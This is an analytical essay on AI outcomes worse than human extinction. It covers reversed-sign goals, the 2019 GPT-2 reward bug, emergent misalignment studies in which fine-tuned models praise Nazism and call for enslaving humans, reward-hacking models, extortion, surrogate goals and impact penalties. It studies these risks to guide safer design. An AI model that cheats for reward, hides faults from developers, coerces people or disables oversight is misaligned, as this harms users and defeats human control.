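A survival guarantee could also fail people under an AI that fully obeys its owners. Suppose a small group controls a powerful system whose one fixed rule is to keep humans alive. The rule would stop the owners from killing everyone else, but not from keeping them in servitude.

Sotala and Gloor point out that many societies have treated cruelty as public entertainment, as the Romans did with gladiators, and that many people today still want criminals to suffer. Better technology could let rulers keep prisoners alive indefinitely, or heal their victims to hurt them again. A survival guarantee would make this worse, because the system would save the victims each time and they couldn't escape by dying.

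Sotala and Gloor also consider a case with no ruling group, in which an AI gives every living person a planet or a galaxy and sets no rules for what happens there. They think this would practically guarantee that some owners would inflict widespread cruelty. If only one person in a million did so, a population of eight billion would produce 8,000 such places. The digitised dictators in Yudkowsky and Soares's list arise in a similar way, because the AI in that scenario does nothing to anyone after the upload.

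This mechanism depends on people who have immense power and want to hurt or dominate others. Sotala and Gloor report an argument by Ben West that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". They run factory farms because that is the most efficient way to produce meat, and they would stop if growing it from cells became cheaper. Machines have already reduced the demand for forced labour, and once they do every job better than people can, nobody will have an economic reason to own slaves. A mostly selfish ruler might then give everyone a comfortable life because doing so would cost almost nothing.

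But besides labour, some powerful people want to feel that they rank above others, and cheap machines don't satisfy that wish. Such a ruler might provide luxury and have the system alter people's minds to make them grateful for it. Even if, as optimists sometimes reply, at least a few of the powerful will be generous and set aside reserves where everyone else can live happily, that gives no reason to think that most people would end up in one.

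A floor against suffering would help here only if the owners couldn't remove it. That condition is hard to meet because the floor has to restrain the same people who command the system.

### How likely these outcomes are

Storage, overprotection and study can happen without a wish to harm people. DiGiovanni would class the resulting suffering as incidental, meaning a side effect of pursuing some large goal. Human cruelty causes agential suffering, which powerful beings inflict on purpose. Editing is harder to classify, because the AI has definite wishes about people but bears them no ill will.

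Incidental suffering is compatible with a much wider range of AI goals than deliberate cruelty is, so it is more likely, other things being equal. It also tends to be limited, because a system that studies people causes only as much suffering as its research requires, and a system that stores them gains nothing from their distress. A sadistic system would keep causing suffering and might look for worse forms of it.

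Even if decent treatment would take an AI few resources, that may not be enough to prevent the incidental cases. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that 795 million people were going hungry while a third of the world's food was wasted. The comparison is limited. Hunger persists partly because many governments and companies fail to coordinate, and a single AI in control of everything wouldn't have that problem. But it would still have to give hunger some weight before acting to reduce it.

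Attempts to put numbers on these outcomes haven't got far. One approach treats an AI's goal as a random draw in which simpler goals are more likely, so that each extra bit of description halves the probability. If a goal that involves preserving or copying human minds takes more than 200 extra bits to describe, its probability is below

2⁻²⁰⁰ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁶¹

The writer who offered this figure as an illustration thought that 200 bits was probably an underestimate, which would make the outcome even less likely. But the writer didn't trust the method, because nobody knows the right number of bits and AI goals aren't random draws. Developers train AI systems on human data and human tasks, and when systems go wrong they tend to pursue something related to what their developers wanted. The writer concluded that the probability was uncertain.

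The calculation is irrelevant to a survival guarantee. The figure is so small because a random goal is unlikely to involve humans at all, and a working guarantee ensures that humans are involved. Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction, so their view also implies little about how people would live if someone managed to prevent it. The relevant probability is that of bad lives given that people survive. There are only rough guesses at it, such as the one above that many people live fairly reasonably after about half of takeovers.

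Human cruelty seems the hardest of the five to dismiss. It needs a specific motive, but history has many examples of it, and it could happen even if alignment succeeds. That fits Christiano's doubt that misaligned AI accounts for most of the risk of outcomes much worse than death. Storage is a more vivid example but a less convincing route to a fate worse than death, because an indifferent system might leave its prisoners unconscious or find that keeping them comfortable takes few resources. Overprotection depends mostly on how designers write the target, so they may have a better chance of avoiding it.

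### Suffering in policy and public warnings

Some writers want AI policy to deal with suffering directly. Leighton and Veldran (2026) argue in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* that the field has largely overlooked intense, large-scale suffering. Many of the risk scenarios they list would leave people alive.

| Category | Scenarios that a survival guarantee would permit |
|---|---|
| Human misuse of AI | Governments use AI for surveillance, repression and punishment |
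| Uncontrolled, misaligned AI | AI exploits humans as resources, hurts them as a side effect, or inflicts suffering to secure compliance |
| Uncontrolled AI with flawed values | AI locks in the status quo, or replicates lives that contain severe, chronic suffering |

They put the most emphasis on the last category, in which the AI has learned human values faithfully but the values themselves are flawed. They argue that aligning AI with society as it is would risk making society's moral blind spots permanent. This adds to the five mechanisms because an AI that kept today's population in today's conditions would store nobody and experiment on nobody, but people who now live in severe pain would remain in it.

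Their list also includes an AI that eliminates all sentient life out of "benevolence". A rule against suffering alone would permit this, since a world without people contains no human suffering. This is a good reason to add a floor against suffering to a survival guarantee rather than replace the guarantee with the floor.

Leighton and Veldran recommend that policymakers and developers prioritize preventing suffering, assess how AI systems affect it, keep AI under responsible human control, and pursue international cooperation around compassionate values. The second recommendation is the most concrete. Human control would help against an indifferent AI but not against cruel controllers, which is presumably why Leighton and Veldran specify responsible control.

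In *Governing to prevent the worst suffering*, Leighton, who directs the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering, applies the same priority well beyond AI, to problems such as dying patients who can't get morphine. *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* also proposes a separate area of work on the subject, on the grounds that suffering has received comparatively little attention.

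*AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* focuses more on persuasion, arguing that warnings of extinction have failed to slow the leaders racing to build powerful AI and that warnings of suffering might work better. Its example is medieval nobles, who paid for cathedrals and monasteries because they feared hell more than death. The essay proposes asking leaders for their "P(suffering)" as well as their "P(doom)", the usual shorthand for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. It also argues directly against settling for bare survival, because a system could obey the command to keep humans alive and still trap them in an unbearable existence.

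The essay concedes that such suffering is less likely than extinction. One reader doubted that warnings of extinction fail because the death of everyone's children and grandchildren doesn't sound bad enough. The reader also thought that suffering risks were even more speculative, and that comparing them to hell would make them easier to dismiss as religion in scientific language. Someone replied that religious language might appeal to some of the American politicians who most need persuading, and that when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate that AI might kill everyone, people thought he meant job losses. This anecdote is weak evidence that powerful people ignore talk of extinction, and it doesn't show that they would pay more attention to talk of suffering.

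The essay's practical proposal, which is easier to assess, is that regulators could stop arguing about uncertain probabilities and act on behaviour they can observe. Under this proposal, a system that makes threats, simulates pain or manipulates emotions to keep control has already failed. This test might catch an AI that rules by coercion. It would be much less useful against storage or overprotection, because a system that seals people in vaults or gently refuses to let them leave doesn't need to threaten anyone.

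## The view that partly humane values are more dangerous than none

Unlike the first two views, the third implies that people might be safer with an AI that had no concern for them at all. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has little reason to hurt anyone on purpose, but a small fault might lead one built around what people love and dread to do so. A floor against suffering could add to this danger, because an AI must be able to recognise suffering to enforce it.

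### Distance from the worst designs

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the argument in 2017 on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment. He uses *hyperexistential risk* to mean the risk that an AI produces an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He thinks designers should keep their systems far from any design that would do this, so that no small change could turn one into the other.

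Suppose someone wrote down an exact measure of human values, V, which gives better worlds higher scores, and built an AI to maximise it. Adding a minus sign would make the AI maximise −V instead, and so aim for the world people would find most horrible. A cosmic ray that hit the wrong part of the computer's memory could make that change. The more accurately V measured what people care about, the worse the reversed AI would be.

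Another agent could use the same information to extort the AI. It could threaten to create the world that V ranks lowest, and might carry out the threat if the AI refused. A survival guarantee already gives such an agent a reason to threaten people's lives, and a floor against suffering would also give it a reason to threaten them with torture.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that these errors are likely. A calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is very close in design to one that gives −34, but nobody worries much about this because engineers try to prevent the fault. He thinks trying to prevent faults may also be the best anyone can do about extinction, since any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that would destroy it. Far fewer goals would lead to fates worse than death, because most simple goals would just kill everyone. Designers can therefore stay far from such fates, and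 the stakes are high enough to make even a tiny reduction in risk worthwhile.

The argument counts more heavily against some floors than others. In the invented example with three prices, suppose an error reverses the floor at zero, so that everyone must live at zero or below. The cheapest way to do that is option A, at −5, which the system would also have chosen with no floor. The reversed floor requires bad lives, but not the worst possible ones. By contrast, a system that maximises a welfare score would, if reversed, use everything it had to lower the score. A floor that penalises suffering more the deeper it gets has the same weakness, because reversing it would reward deeper suffering, so a fixed minimum seems safer.

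### A decoy as the worst possible event

One apparent solution is to give the AI something harmless to dread. Yudkowsky considers an AI that maximises

U = V + W

where W makes a certain piece of paper, with a meaningless string of characters on it, the worst thing that can happen. If the sign of U flips, the AI covers the universe with pieces of paper. Everyone dies, but the result is no worse than paperclips. An extortionist would also threaten to make the paper rather than to hurt people.

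The decoy has to be bad enough that a reversed system would spend all its resources on it. Suppose one unit of resources can raise V by 5 if spent on good lives, lower V by 5 if spent on misery, or lower W by 10 if spent on decoys. The effect of an error then depends on where it occurs.

| Part that the error reverses | What the system maximises | Where its resources go |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | V + W | Good lives |
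| All of U | −V − W | Decoys |
| V only | −V + W | Misery |
| W only | V − W | Decoys |

The decoy protects people from misery if all of U flips, but not if V flips alone. It also adds a new risk, because an error in W would destroy a world that was otherwise going well.

Yudkowsky's own objection is that the AI would remove the decoy. An AI that can rewrite itself or build a successor will judge possible successors by its present values. The only reason anyone would make those pieces of paper is that W ranks them as terrible, so the surest way to prevent them is to leave W out. The decoy works only if U ranks it below torture, and in the invented numbers U scores a universe of decoys as twice as bad as a universe of misery. If a successor might suffer a reversed sign, the AI would therefore rather it tortured people than made paper, which gives the AI a reason to delete the decoy.

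*Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, a list of possible measures against extreme suffering, suggests that building safeguards into an AI's goals, such as a "never cause suffering" component in the reward, might take away its incentive to remove them. The decoy shows that being part of the goal isn't always enough. A floor should last longer than the decoy, though, because people can suffer whether or not the AI has one, so deleting it wouldn't make suffering less likely.

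Yudkowsky also considers a decoy event that would happen at least once anyway, so that the AI couldn't prevent it by deleting W. The event would have to be easy to prevent, or the AI would neglect everything else to stop it. Another idea, which an online commenter attributes to Stuart Armstrong, dispenses with the decoy. Let G be a score between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and let X be a trivial switch that the AI can set to 1 or −1. The AI maximises

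X × G

Normally the system sets X to 1 and makes G as high as it can. If an error makes it minimise the product of X and G, it sets X to −1 and still makes G as high as it can. This protects against a reversal of the whole goal, but not against an error inside G.

### One label for death and everything worse

Yudkowsky prefers to leave the dangerous information out of the AI. He has in mind an early, limited AI that carries out particular tasks and avoids affecting the world in any way its operators haven't approved. It would therefore avoid terrible effects without needing a description of them. Even if its goals were reversed, it couldn't aim for a fate worse than death, because it couldn't work out what people would count as one. He also thinks an early AI shouldn't try to learn human values in general, because whatever identifies the best worlds also identifies the worst.

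An AI that learns from examples might still be acceptable if its labelers give death and everything worse than death the same "bad" label. He considers this only a first step and warns that simple errors might still lead the AI to the true V.

The shared label conflicts with the purpose of a floor. The label is enough while some option keeps everyone alive and well, because the AI can avoid everything "bad". But if it has to choose between a painless death for everyone and lifelong torment, both have the same label, so it will choose on other grounds, such as cost. In the invented example, if options B and C were unavailable, death would cost nothing and misery (option A) would cost one unit, so the system would let everyone die. It would avoid misery only by luck, since it would have chosen misery if that had cost less than death.

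Because death and torment share a label, the AI would also judge a plan with a 10% chance of killing everyone to be as dangerous as one with a 10% chance of tormenting everyone. A floor against suffering is supposed to make the AI more careful about the second plan, so it has to rank torment as worse than death.

One reader of Yudkowsky's article objected that if events forced the AI to choose between an existential and a hyperexistential catastrophe, it wouldn't care which one happened. It also wouldn't grant the wish of a severely ill person who begged for death. The reader added that the seriousness of the problem depends on how often such choices come up. If they are very rare and reversed signs are less rare, the shared label may still be the better choice.

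Another reader doubted that any method could teach an AI what people value without also teaching it what they hate. To find out whether someone values being free of pain, the AI has to compare that state with being in pain. The label shared by torture and death can stop the AI from learning that torture is worse, but the AI may be able to infer this from other things it knows.

### The near miss

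Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, extends the worry beyond reversed signs to *near misses*, in which an AI's values are close to human ones but wrong in a way that produces great suffering. As designers move an AI's goals away from something like making paperclips and towards human values, they become more likely to get its values almost right. Such an AI may create many creatures of the kind that people sympathise with, and therefore many that can suffer.

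Suppose people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong. The brains it builds might have severe depression or schizophrenia. Each would suffer much less than the victims of a reversed AI, because the AI wouldn't be trying to hurt them, but there could be an astronomical number of them.

People sometimes cause near misses too. Some Buddhists buy caged birds to free them, which gives traders a reason to trap more, and hunters may wait nearby to recapture the freed birds. During the 2016 American presidential election, a technician on Hillary Clinton's campaign called a fraudulent email "legitimate" when he meant to type "illegitimate". Hackers then got into the campaign chairman's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

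Tomasik's arithmetic is unsettling for anyone who wants to put an aversion to suffering into an AI. Suppose that the future will by default contain a millionth of all the suffering that an AI could create. A perfect aversion to suffering could at best prevent that millionth, whereas a reversed one would create the whole amount. If p is the probability of a reversal, the aversion does more harm than good when

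p > 10⁻⁶

He calls this calculation simplistic. He thinks concern for suffering is probably very useful among people who study these questions, but is less sure that anyone should try to specify it in an AI. The calculation also assumes that reversing an AI's aversion to suffering would make it create as much suffering as it could. That holds for an AI that tries to minimise suffering, but much less clearly for one that has to keep each person above a threshold.

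Reversed signs and misbuilt minds also call for different precautions. An AI that valued happiness and ignored suffering would be fairly safe if its values were reversed, since it would only try to prevent happiness. But if they weren't reversed, it might fill the universe with minds that it wrongly took to be happy. An AI that cared only about preventing suffering wouldn't create those minds, but it would be horrific if reversed. A floor against suffering for a fixed human population gives the AI no reason to create vast numbers of people, so it mostly avoids the problem of misbuilt minds.

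Tomasik compares the effect of alignment research on the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve in economics. With no such research, an AI ends up with a goal like making paperclips, and the risk is close to zero. The risk rises to a peak as research increases, then falls, reaching zero if the research is perfect. More research therefore makes a near miss more likely before the peak and less likely after it, but nobody knows where the peak is. Tomasik suggests that research aimed at avoiding near misses would do more good than raising or lowering the total amount of alignment work.

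The curve shows the risk from near misses alone, and Tomasik isn't sure that total expected suffering has the same shape. A paperclip maximiser would simulate creatures in agony if the results were useful, whereas a near-miss AI might have enough human feeling to avoid the worst torture. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand what makes a mind conscious and create far fewer minds that can suffer. Tomasik is unsure which kind of AI is worse overall, though he thinks reversed signs could be terrible enough to dominate the comparison even if they are very unlikely.

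A similar dispute appears in the comments on *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, an essay on technical ways to prevent extreme suffering. One commenter argued that the worst failures would not arise if nobody had ever tried to align AI. Someone replied that a completely misaligned AI could also cause suffering as a side effect, or get into conflicts with aligned ones. They added that because some alignment work is already happening, more of it might make a near miss either more or less likely. This seems right, and it makes the curve less relevant in practice. Developers already train AI systems on human writing and reward them for being helpful, so the safe left-hand end of the curve is probably out of reach.

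### The reversed sign of 2019

A reversed sign has already ruined a real training run. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, described an early attempt at OpenAI to train a language model on human judgments. The model was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In one task it had to continue short passages from books in a positive tone. People looked at four continuations at a time and picked the best, and a second network learned to predict their choices. Training then pushed the language model to maximise

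r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the predicted human rating of a piece of text, π is the text's probability under the model being trained, and ρ is its probability under the original model. The second term is a penalty that stops the model from drifting into text the original model would be very unlikely to produce, and β sets the penalty's strength. When everything worked, 5,000 comparisons were enough. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), people preferred the trained model's positive continuations to the original's 88% of the time.

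After the team reorganised some code, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the combined effect was to keep the text natural while driving its rating down. In effect, training maximised

−r − β log(π/ρ)

The raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues were asleep during training and noticed only when it had finished. They called the result "maximally bad output" and suggested that any rater should be able to halt a training run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can stop the line by pulling a cord.

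This is good evidence that competent engineers can make sign errors, and that the resulting system can still be fluent and purposeful. It also closely fits Yudkowsky's warning, since the instruction meant to keep out explicit text ended up defining the reversed system's target. But it was a single accident in a system with one explicit reward, and the team could discard the model. A superintelligence might not store its values where one sign error could reverse them. Its developers would also have many chances to notice that it was doing the opposite of what they wanted, unless the error came late or the system hid it.

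Many other sign errors would have less dramatic effects. An online commenter gave the example of a website that sorts comments by votes. Reversing the sorting order would put the worst-rated comments first, which is the opposite of what the designers wanted. If each upvote instead lowered a comment's score, comments with no votes would rise to the top, which is merely odd. The commenter thought most sign errors in an AI would resemble the second error and lead to paperclips or a system that doesn't work.

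### Narrow training and broad hostility

More recent experiments show that a helpful model can become hostile without a sign error. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. Afterwards it wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. Its replies to innocent questions also began to include claims that AIs should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and harmful advice. It gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Betley, Warncke and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*, and first reported it in February 2025.

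In the control experiments, models trained on secure code did not turn hostile in this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model picks up an apparent intention to harm the user and then behaves in other settings like someone with that intention. Training on lists of numbers can have the same effect. The researchers told one model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue number sequences, and its continuations included numbers such as 666 and 911. A second model, trained on these sequences without seeing the instruction, also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the questions resembled its training data.

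*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports similar results from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of copying examples. Models that learned to cheat for reward became more misaligned in general. Telling a model during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, reduced the effect. Training it beforehand on documents written to give it a harmless view of cheating did not reduce the effect, even though tests suggested the model had absorbed that view.

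These models became hostile, when they might have been expected to become incompetent or indifferent, and that matters for the debate about floors. Christiano couldn't see how spite would help an AI in training, but something like spite appeared here even though it was of no use in the training tasks. Small changes to a model that has learned about people from human writing can evidently bring out a malicious character as well as a careless one.

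There are good reasons to doubt that this previews a malevolent superintelligence. Betley and colleagues describe the harm as diffuse, with no goal behind it. Writing that humans deserve slavery is very different from working to enslave them, and at a rate of 20%, four answers in five were not misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect varies across questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which tests eight models and thirteen sets of training data, warns that two models with the same overall rate can be misaligned in entirely different ways. A rate of 20% could reflect mostly reckless advice or mostly cruelty, and only the cruelty would be of much relevance to fates worse than death.

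In one of the experiments, Betley and colleagues compared a raw 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba with a version that had already been trained to be helpful, and the raw model gave misaligned answers more often. This points away from the near-miss argument, under which the almost-aligned model might be expected to turn out worse. They urge caution about the exact rates, because insecure code and hostile answers were hard to tell apart in this test. The raw model had also learned from a huge amount of human writing, so it was hardly an example of an AI with no connection to human values.

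### Whether anyone can still withhold the idea of suffering

Yudkowsky's preferred design depends on the AI not knowing what people consider worse than death. That may have been a reasonable hope in 2017, but today's language models learn from text full of illness, war, torture and revenge, and can discuss all of it. If a superintelligence is developed from such models, it will already have the concept of suffering, so including a floor in its goals would add little to what it knows.

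The research on emergent misalignment supports this reply in part. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that can push the model towards misaligned behaviour. The model already had this "toxic persona" before it was trained to be an assistant, and in its original training text the pattern responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the sources of such patterns in four other models and found recurring stories about villainous characters, domination and harmful agency. Developers could try to filter these stories out, but they would also have to remove much of history, medicine and literature, and a capable system might work out the missing ideas from what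 remained.

But an AI can know about suffering without having a goal that refers to it. A paperclip maximiser could understand torture perfectly and have no interest in causing it. Yudkowsky worries that a small change could turn the knowledge into a goal, and the same experiments are less reassuring on that point. Vetter and colleagues made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time by strengthening a single internal pattern. Apparently, a fairly simple intervention can make a concept already in the network start directing its behaviour. The reverse intervention brought misaligned models almost back to normal. This may let developers detect and correct a shift, which they could not do if they merely hoped that the AI knew nothing about suffering.

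### Harmless targets for threats

Extortion needs a different answer, because an extortionist can learn what people fear without any help from the AI's design. One proposal is to give the AI a *surrogate goal*, a harmless extra concern that extortionists can target instead of people. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Alice wants Bob out of a market, and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against his business if he stays. Bob has an AI agent handle the matter, and makes it care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out that threat, Bob loses nothing.

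For a superintelligence, the hope would be that an enemy threatens to destroy something worthless rather than to torture people. This resembles Yudkowsky's decoy, except that the AI ranks the surrogate as equally bad as the real harm, while the decoy has to rank as worse than the real harm. By its own values, the AI would gain nothing if a threat against people replaced a threat against the surrogate, so it seems to have less reason to delete the surrogate.

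If Bob's agent ranks the two threats equally, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob could make the agent slightly less willing to give in when she threatens his business. But if Alice then ignored the surrogate through incompetence, the agent would respond to an ordinary threat differently from how Bob would otherwise want. Alice also has to believe that the agent really cares about the burning money. A surrogate does not dependably protect against a reversed sign, because a reversed AI would have as much reason to cause the real harm as the harmless one.

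Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and sampled each model's decision 20 times per scenario. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to pay for a listing in its directory or face damaging rumours. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead. A model succeeded if it gave in to the threat to burn money as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary threat.

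Simply instructing the models worked poorly. Two other methods did much better. One was training a model on examples, which was tested only with GPT-3.5. The other used three separate steps, in which the model decided whether a message contained a surrogate threat, rewrote it as the ordinary threat, and answered the rewritten version without seeing the original. With this second method, the models' decisions also changed by only about 1–5% across 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, compared with about 9% for the trained model. Such changes matter because an agent that took the surrogate too seriously might, for instance, waste effort campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes.

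The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and could only give in or refuse. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method gave results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The researchers also had to tell the models not to give in to pointless threats, since even strong models often did so by default. In real disputes, a threat may affect third parties, and the target may be able to fight back in ways that have no obvious equivalent when the threat is to burn money. The tests did not include an opponent trying to find out whether the agent's concern was genuine. A superintelligent extortionist would try to find out, and would have reason to go back to threatening people if it decided the concern was fake.

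## What non-interference targets prevent and what they allow

Anyone who fears giving an AI a description of suffering may prefer to tell it to leave people alone. This seems to require no definition of welfare, because a system that doesn't affect people can't make their lives worse, whatever "worse" means. Researchers have tried to make the idea precise by penalising an AI for changing the world, protecting people's ability to pursue their goals, and forbidding an AI to cross the boundaries around people.

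### Penalties for side effects

An impact penalty takes points away from an AI for changing its surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted an agent that crosses a room to walk around a vase in its path, even if nobody has told it that vases matter. Their agent maximises

r − βd

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β sets how heavily that counts. One of their measures, *relative reachability*, is

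d = the average, over all states s, of max(R(b, s) − R(x, s), 0)

Here x is the present state of the world, b is the baseline, and R measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent could get from one state to another. The agent loses points for every state that it could have reached from the baseline and now can't, or can reach only by a longer route. Breaking a vase puts every state with that vase intact out of reach, and the agent loses more points for breaking a hundred vases.

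Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, extend this from states to goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent some extra goals, which can be random, and penalises each action a in proportion to

Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

where Qᵢ is how well the agent could go on to do at extra goal i. An action is costly if it changes what the agent could achieve, for better or worse. Disabling an off switch is therefore costly, because an agent that stays on can pursue goals that it otherwise couldn't. In five small grid worlds, an agent with this penalty passed every test, while one without it failed three. In a simpler version, as few as five random goals were enough to prevent some side effects.

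Neither formula has a term for people or their welfare. Both need a baseline, and a badly chosen one can make an agent interfere to keep things as they were. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a tiny simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square for a reward of 50. The agent can take the dish off the belt or leave it, and both routes are equally long. A score of 1 means ideal behaviour, and 0 means the agent took the dish.

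An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on average over 20 runs. The relative reachability and attainable utility penalties both reduced the score to 0 when the baseline was the starting state. The agent took the food away because it could never get back to the starting state once the customer had eaten. Agents scored close to 1 with either the *inaction* baseline or the *stepwise inaction* baseline. The first is the world as it would be if the agent had never done anything, and the second is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

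These results are a proof of concept. Exact relative reachability compares every possible state with every other, which is impractical outside such small worlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extended attainable utility preservation to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusted the penalty's weight while the system runs, which gives guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. But someone has to decide which outcomes are undesirable, so this kind of guarantee seems to require a standard of good and bad, which non-interference targets were meant to avoid.

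### Non-obstruction

These penalties protect the agent's own options, in the hope that it can still serve whatever goal its designers really meant. Turner later proposed a condition on people's options, which he calls *non-obstruction*. Let V(on) be how well a person could achieve some goal with the AI switched on, and V(off) how well they could achieve it with the AI switched off. The AI is non-obstructive if

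V(on) ≥ V(off), for every goal in a chosen set

A calculator meets this condition. A paperclip maximiser fails it for nearly every goal except making paperclips, and an AI dictator that enforces today's human values fails it for most other goals. Turner offers the condition as a way of thinking about AI systems, not as a design, because nobody can write down what a person would do in pursuit of every possible goal. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) formally analyse the condition alongside *shutdown instructability*, a variant of corrigibility that they prove avoids harm to the user.

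Turner recognises that the comparison with V(off) can give strange answers. If a hostile AI would soon have killed everyone anyway, a system that kills everyone counts as obstructing nobody. The comparison also permits misery, since the system may keep people in camps if they would have ended up there without it.

The choice of goals also matters. Turner imagines an AI that helps with most goals but prevents torture. This AI is non-obstructive only if the set of goals leaves out torture, because stopping a torturer whose goal is in the set breaks the rule.

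### Boundaries around people

In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch argues that game theory and bargaining theory lack a concept of the boundaries of living systems. He defines these boundaries as directed Markov blankets in a later post, from October 2022, listed in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*. A Markov blanket is a layer that carries all influence between an inside and an outside, so anyone who knows the layer's full state learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. "Directed" means that the definition separates inward influence from outward influence. An AI that talks to someone acts through the layer, whereas one that rewires their brain bypasses it.

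David Dalrymple (davidad) built a safety plan partly on this work. His *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* proposes the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis*, which says that there is a set of features of the world's future, simple enough for people to understand, and that keeping them all near zero is feasible and would make existential safety very likely. Boundary violations are his leading candidate for these features. *Safety First*, an essay made up mostly of material on his plans, compares this to how someone who knows nothing about music can still protect your hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels.

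The plan's supporters admit that it has limits. *Safety First* warns that a partial solution might be good enough for a few weeks but risky for decades. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which other researchers wrote after discussions with Dalrymple, reports his view that boundary rules would stop people dying of violence or pandemics but probably not of cancer, because cancer grows inside the boundary. In March 2024 he wrote that Safeguarded AI, his research programme at the British agency ARIA, had largely overtaken the original draft.

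### Four cases

The proposals agree about some kinds of mistreatment and differ about others.

| What the system does | Impact penalty | Non-obstruction | Boundary rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks people in | Costly | Forbidden | Forbidden, if the rules cover freedom of movement |
| Experiments on people | Costly if the effects last | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Takes the sunlight or land they live on | Depends on the baseline | Depends on the baseline | Allowed, unless the rules add a right to resources |
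| Stands by while people torture one another or starve | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, unless the system must also defend boundaries, and even then people may starve |

Non-obstruction addresses imprisonment most directly, because a prisoner can achieve very little of what a free person can. Impact penalties are less dependable. A system that can release its prisoners can still reach every state in which they are free, so a version of relative reachability that ignores how many steps this takes might not penalise imprisonment at all. An attainable utility penalty would probably penalise mass imprisonment, because a system can achieve much more when nobody can resist it. But a large enough reward outweighs any penalty. Krakovna and colleagues intend this, because some tasks require effects that would be penalised, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

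A boundary rule has a different gap. If the boundary is a person's skin, the rule allows someone to build walls around that person's house. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple says he wants boundaries to express injunctions against both doing harm and disrespecting autonomy. A rule that achieved this would also forbid the walls.

Experiments on unwilling people are the easiest case for boundary rules, because a needle or a scalpel plainly crosses a boundary. But surgery crosses the same boundary, so a strict protector might stop an operation that the patient had agreed to. Non-obstruction also forbids experiments on people who would otherwise be free, but it doesn't cover people whom the system creates to experiment on, whether in a laboratory or a simulation. They wouldn't exist without the system, so there is no V(off) to compare their lives with. A boundary rule could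 protect them if its definition of people included them.

The choice of baseline matters most when a system blocks sunlight. The inaction baseline compares the world with how it would be without the system, so people count as far worse off for as long as the darkness lasts. The stepwise baseline compares it with the world as it is now, so people count as losing nothing more once the sunlight is gone. For illustration, suppose that blocking the Sun earns a system 1 point a year, and that the difference it makes to the world carries a penalty of 100 points. Under the inaction baseline the penalty applies every year, so the system never gains. Under the stepwise baseline it applies only once, so the system starts to come out ahead after a century, and one that gives enough weight to later points would block the Sun.

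Stepwise inaction is also the baseline that behaved best in the grid worlds, so designers can't simply discard it. Krakovna and colleagues tested an agent that earned 50 points for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. Under the inaction baseline, many versions of the penalty led the agent to rescue the vase, collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the penalty continued to count the unbroken vase as a side effect. Similarly, a system with the inaction baseline could have a reason to feed a starving child once and then undo the rescue.

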